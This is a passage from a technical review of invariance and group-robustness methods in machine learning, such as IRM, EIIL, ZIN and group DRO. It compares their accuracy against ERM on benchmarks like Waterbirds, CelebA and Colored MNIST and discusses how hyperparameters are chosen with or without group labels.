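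The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the cuts, because ZIN also used a different number of groups, two by default instead of five. Lin and colleagues report no variation between runs for this task and do not explain how they chose the penalty weight. Still, hand-cut labels are a guess about the environments, so beating IRM with those labels is a weaker result than beating IRM with the true environments.

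### Comparisons by other researchers

Researchers who propose a method choose its test data and often its settings, so comparisons by other researchers are more informative. Most of these comparisons use real environment labels for every method, so they measure how much an invariance method can gain from good labels, without the errors that inferring groups can introduce.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. They ran nine algorithms on seven data sets with three rules for choosing settings, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best methods. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, describe a similar result from WILDS, a benchmark of seven real-world data sets. Neither IRM nor CORAL beat ERM on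 any of them, and on tumour images both were more than ten points worse.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight algorithms on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the X-rays, no method consistently did much better than ERM. They also created artificial shifts, for example by adding a variable that copied the patient's outcome but was wrong for a different share of patients in each environment. Some methods then did slightly better than ERM on the intensive-care records, but only when the spurious correlation was strong.

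Qiao and Low's more recent comparison shows where the benefit of exact labels comes from. They divided Waterbirds and CelebA into environments in two ways. In the first, each of the four combinations of label and spurious feature was its own environment. In the second, they made two mixed environments, each with half of the common examples, but one had a third of the rare examples and the other had two thirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy without added label noise.

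| | Waterbirds, two mixed environments | Waterbirds, four exact groups | CelebA, two mixed environments | CelebA, four exact groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 86.7% | 71.7% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 84.9% | 71.9% | 87.6% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 87.0% | 75.4% | 88.0% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 87.4% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

In this experiment, ERM also used the environment labels, because it weighted every environment equally. With the exact groups, this balancing alone raised ERM's accuracy by 5 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. The penalties added at most another 1.2 points. With the mixed environments, IRM scored three points lower than ERM on Waterbirds and nearly four points higher on CelebA, but the CelebA results varied by about as much between runs.

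Qiao and Low suggest that the mixed environments were too similar for a penalty to work. They put the difference in spurious correlation between environments at less than two percentage points, although from the image counts it should be about three on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST the difference is ten. They add that gender may be harder to learn from a photograph than hair colour, which would make ERM less likely to rely on it. On four DomainBed data sets with noisy class labels, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM, and the most accurate method was Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and needs no environment labels.

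In an April 2026 study, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy maps the regions of each image that influenced a model's prediction, then clusters the maps to find different decision strategies. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small. The methods they tested included group DRO but no invariance penalty, and they did not use EIIL or XRM to infer the groups.

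Delzer and Bender found that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved accuracy most consistently. It needs no group labels because it adds altered images that change a model's prediction. Bender helped invent it, so the comparison is not independent for that method.

### Large pretrained models

Environment labels help less when the pretrained model is large. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compares ordinary training on pooled data (pooled ERM) with a version that adds information about the environment to the image features. It uses PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, and takes features from CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Adding the environment information usually helped, especially with medium-sized models, but it helped little or not at all with the largest ones. Pooled ERM on the largest CLIP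 model already averaged 98.6% accuracy, leaving almost no room for improvement.

An invariance method can also damage the features a large model learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with an adversarial method, which trains the features so that a second network cannot identify the environment from them. This did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it made the model lose useful pretrained features. On the most extreme shifts, every method that retrained the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

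*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average accuracy over five benchmarks of 70.3% for CLIP without training, 74.3% for ERM and 79.0% for its own method, which merges models trained on the source environments. These results come from the method's inventors, and merging models uses environment labels differently from an invariance penalty.

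Pretraining also makes such results harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* cites evidence that CLIP does well on supposedly unfamiliar styles partly because it saw them in pretraining. When other researchers retrained CLIP on natural images only, its accuracy on shifted data fell to about that of models trained on ImageNet. Even if the fine-tuning data contains no sketches, the model may have seen them in pretraining, in which case its accuracy on sketches is weak evidence of whether a penalty found invariant features.

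These studies use known environments, so they are only indirect evidence about inferred groups. EIIL and similar methods also have difficulty with a strong pretrained model, because it makes few mistakes. If most of those mistakes come from ambiguous images or wrong labels, grouping examples by them will not isolate a spurious feature.

### Random groups as a control

A simple way to test whether inferred groups help is to replace them with random groups. If the method does as well with random groups, its gain did not come from finding environments. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey, recommended this test for methods that use environment labels and described methods without them as scarce and uncompetitive. Few of the comparisons discussed here include the test.

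*Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) shuffled the labels recording which medical centre each image came from, then retrained two methods that use these labels to separate features. Both became less accurate at a new centre. The true labels therefore helped these methods, but the result does not show that either would beat ERM. The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since their own method treats every image as a separate environment and needs no such labels.

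A random split removes both the penalty's comparison between groups and the extra weight on a small group of unusual examples. A third run that keeps the inferred groups and their weights but omits the penalty separates these effects. The census experiment with EIIL described earlier included all three runs, and about five sixths of the gain over random groups came from the weights.

### Settings chosen with group labels

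A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them to choose its settings. The penalty weight, the number of training steps and the stopping point can each determine whether a model relies on the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that all the methods in its comparison use group labels to choose the final model, including those designed to work without them. It selects the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how they would perform for a user without group labels.

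*ProME* compares candidate partitions by the final predictor each one produces. Its validation data carry group labels, so those labels can influence which partition is chosen. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on mixed shifts, state that group identities may define the evaluation, data splits or validation even when their method infers its training environments. For some comparisons, they chose settings on one run and kept them fixed for all five, which at least avoids tuning the settings to each run.

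The way settings are chosen can reverse a result. EIIL's inventors used settings tuned on balanced validation data, and EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points over ERM. When Huang and colleagues chose settings on validation data distributed like the training data, EIIL scored 4 points below ERM. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how well ERM did, so the choice of settings may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about DomainBed, where most of the gains on Colored MNIST disappeared once settings were no longer chosen using the test environment.

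*SAGE* (2026) sorts methods by where they use group labels. On Waterbirds, group DRO, which uses labels in both training and validation, reached 89.9% worst-group accuracy. LfF and CnC, which use them only in validation, reached 78.0% and 88.5%. DISC, which uses no group labels, reached 88.7%. These figures suggest that group labels are not always necessary for a good result, but they compare different methods, so they do not measure how much the labels contribute to any one method.

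### Settings chosen without group labels

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) measures how much group labels in the validation data contribute to the accuracy of a method that reweights the training data using a reference set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with these labels. It fell to 89.3% when the authors used all the validation data as the reference set, without group labels, and chose settings by average accuracy. They note that this requires validation data that resemble the test data.

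Waterbirds meets this condition because its makers balanced the backgrounds in the validation set. Suppose one model follows only the background and another recognises the bird correctly 90% of the time on any background. The background model scores 95% on data like the training set but only 50% on balanced data. Selecting by average accuracy therefore picks the better model here, but only because someone who knew about the background had balanced the validation set before the experiment began.

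When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) chooses settings by the accuracy of the worst class. This helps if most of the errors caused by the spurious feature are in one class. It fails on Colored MNIST, where a model that classifies by colour is right for 85% of the training images in both classes and one that classifies by shape is right for 75%, so the rule selects the colour model.

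Group labels may not be enough either if the validation set is small. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as a hospital with little data might have to, and found that the few examples from rare groups made the choice of settings unreliable. For example, suppose a rare group has ten validation images and 20 models each have a true accuracy of 70% on it. If the models' errors are independent, the best of them will almost always score 90% or more, so the choice among them is mostly luck.

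XRM and EDNIL infer groups in the validation data as well as the training data. This can help select a good penalty weight if the groups are right, but it can't reveal that they are wrong. When the reference model follows colour, a model that predicts from colour fails completely in one inferred group. Worst-group selection therefore selects a model that uses shape on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, although shape is the correct feature only on Colored MNIST.

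### Cross-validation with a label hierarchy

Cross-validation normally trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but this fails if the spurious correlation holds in both parts. In *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* (2022), Toyota and Fukumizu instead use cheaper labels from other environments. Suppose experts have labelled the species of animals in photographs from one region, while photographs from several other regions are labelled only as birds or reptiles. The model learns species from the first region, and an IRM penalty on the bird-or-reptile task discourages features that behave differently between regions.

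The same coarse labels help to choose the penalty weight. For each candidate weight, the procedure is:

1. Train the model on all but one part of the data.
2. On the part left out, measure the species loss in the first region and the bird-or-reptile loss in each of the others.
3. Take the highest of these losses, repeat for every part, and average the results.
4. Choose the weight with the lowest average.

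A coarse loss underestimates the loss on the full task. If $y$ is the species and $z$ the coarse label, then

$$-\log p(y\mid\Phi(x))=-\log p(z\mid\Phi(x))-\log p(y\mid z,\Phi(x)).$$

An improved version estimates the missing last term from the region with species labels and adds it to the coarse loss in the other regions. This assumes that telling bird species apart is about equally hard in every region.

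For the simpler version, Toyota and Fukumizu proved that the procedure selects the right weight if one candidate keeps exactly the invariant features and the environments differ enough. They differ enough when a model that keeps a spurious feature does so badly in at least one other environment that its coarse loss there exceeds the invariant model's loss on the full task. The correction lowers this threshold. In a simulation where the extra environment became gradually more similar to the training one, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 21.8% without the correction, but only from 52.7% to 50.2% with it.

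The table compares ways of choosing the settings of the same method. In the last row, the settings were chosen using the test environment, which a user could not do.

| How settings were chosen | Colored MNIST, ten digits | ImageNet, 3 classes | ImageNet, 7 classes | ImageNet, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 50.0% | 64.1% | 61.2% | 54.4% |
| One environment left out at a time | 46.0% | 52.5% | 57.2% | 52.8% |
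| Coarse labels | 60.6% | 65.2% | 62.2% | 55.6% |
| Coarse labels with correction | 61.8% | 66.6% | 62.2% | 55.6% |
| Test environment | 65.7% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 55.6% |

ERM scored 43.3% on this version of Colored MNIST and between 35.7% and 50.7% on the ImageNet tasks. Using the hierarchy to choose settings clearly helped on Colored MNIST, but on ImageNet it gave accuracy only one to three points higher than using ordinary held-out data. Both tests were also favourable because the coarse labels covered the test conditions. On Colored MNIST they came from five environments, one of which had the same colour pattern as the test environment, and on ImageNet they came from both the training and test environments. Even with these labels, the method still required an environment label for each example.

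### Testing the representation itself

Accuracy on one shifted test set doesn't show whether a representation is invariant, since the spurious feature might happen to work there. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, therefore proposed measuring invariance directly. For environments $e$ and $e'$, let $q_\Phi(e,e')$ be the average label one would predict in $e$ by using the relation between the representation and the label in $e'$. If that relation is the same everywhere, $q_\Phi(e,e')$ equals $q_\Phi(e,e)$, the true average in $e$. Their criterion is

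$$Q_\Phi=\frac{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Phi(e,e')-q_\Phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Upsilon(e,e')-q_\Upsilon(e,e)\big)^2},$$

where $\Upsilon$ leaves the input unchanged. ERM scores 1 by definition, and lower values are meant to indicate more invariance. A constant representation scores zero, so Tang and Liu recommend considering the criterion together with accuracy.

The criterion compares only averages, so opposite errors can cancel. In one Colored MNIST training environment, 80% of red images and 20% of green images have label 1. In the other, the figures are 90% and 10%. Half the images in each environment are red, so using either environment's relation between colour and label gives an average prediction of 50% in both. Colour therefore adds nothing to the numerator, even though it is the spurious feature. The denominator is zero for the same reason, so the criterion is undefined.

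The practical estimate has a more basic fault. It uses the predictions of one trained model in place of the separate relation in each environment, and weights the inputs from $e'$ to resemble those from $e$. With correct weights and enough data, the average prediction is the same as in $e$, whatever the model has learned. The numerator and denominator both approach zero, so in practice the estimate mainly reflects sampling error and errors in the weights. On stock-market data from later years, Tang and Liu report values of 0.364 for IRMv1 and 0.135 for V-REx, but these may only mean that the models' predictions varied less than ERM's. They report no accuracy for these models.

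A better check would keep the representation fixed, fit a separate classifier on it in each environment, and see whether these classifiers beat a shared one on new data. ZIN's penalty is based on this comparison. The check needs trustworthy environments, so it can test a representation learned from inferred groups only if some real environment labels are available.

### Help and harm

The table lists cases from these experiments and those described earlier. Percentages are accuracies on shifted data, for the worst environment or group where the researchers reported one. House-price figures are squared errors in the worst test period, so lower is better. EIIL produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, on two data sets with the same pooled statistics. ZIN never does worse than ERM in the table, but its inventors ran all of these tests and chose the side information.

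| Data set | Method | Assumption at stake | Did it hold? | ERM | Method | Change against ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | EIIL | ERM follows the spurious feature | Yes | 14.5% | 67.2% | 52.7 points better |
| MCOLOR | EIIL | ERM follows the spurious feature | No | 80.1% | 17.8% | 62.3 points worse |
| Time shift, spurious feature stronger (95% against 80%) | EIIL | ERM follows the spurious feature | Yes | 7.6% | 59.4% | 51.8 points better |
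| Time shift, spurious feature weaker (85% against 90%) | EIIL | ERM follows the spurious feature | No | 57.3% | 16.8% | 40.5 points worse |
| House prices | EIIL | ERM follows the spurious feature | Probably not | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.72 worse |
| Waterbirds, balanced validation data | EIIL with group DRO | Settings suit the shifted data | Yes | 60.3% | 78.7% | 18.4 points better |
| Waterbirds, validation data like the training data | EIIL | Settings suit the shifted data | Doubtful | 72.8% | 68.6% | 4.2 points worse |
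| PC-MNIST | EIIL | Every spurious feature varies between groups | No | 50.6% | 50.6% | None |
| PC-MNIST | SCILL | Every spurious feature varies between groups | Approximately, after weighting | 50.6% | 62.5% | 11.9 points better |
| Eight graph data sets, average score | MoleOOD | Inferred environments expose the spurious part | Doubtful | 65.8 | 61.8 | 4.0 points worse |
| House prices | HRM | Spurious relations differ most between clusters | Unknown | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.10 better |
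| Time shift, spurious feature weaker | ZIN with time | Side information is safe and informative | Yes, by design | 57.3% | 85.4% | 28.1 points better |
| House prices | ZIN with building year | Side information is safe and informative | Plausible | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 better |
| CelebA, smiling | ZIN with one annotation | Side information exposes the spurious feature | Apparently not | 47.6% | 47.6% | None |
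| CelebA, smiling | ZIN with seven annotations | Side information exposes the spurious feature | Largely | 47.6% | 67.3% | 19.7 points better |
| Landcover, Africa | ZIN with location | Location adds nothing beyond the invariant features | Uncertain | 58.3% | 66.1% | 7.8 points better |
| House prices | IRM with decades | Hand-cut groups expose the spurious features | Doubtful | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 worse |
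| Waterbirds, two mixed environments | IRM | The environments differ enough | Doubtful | 81.5% | 78.5% | 3.0 points worse |
| Insurance fraud | IRMv1 with the finest groups | Each group has enough examples | Probably not | 72.8% | 52.1% | 20.7 points worse |
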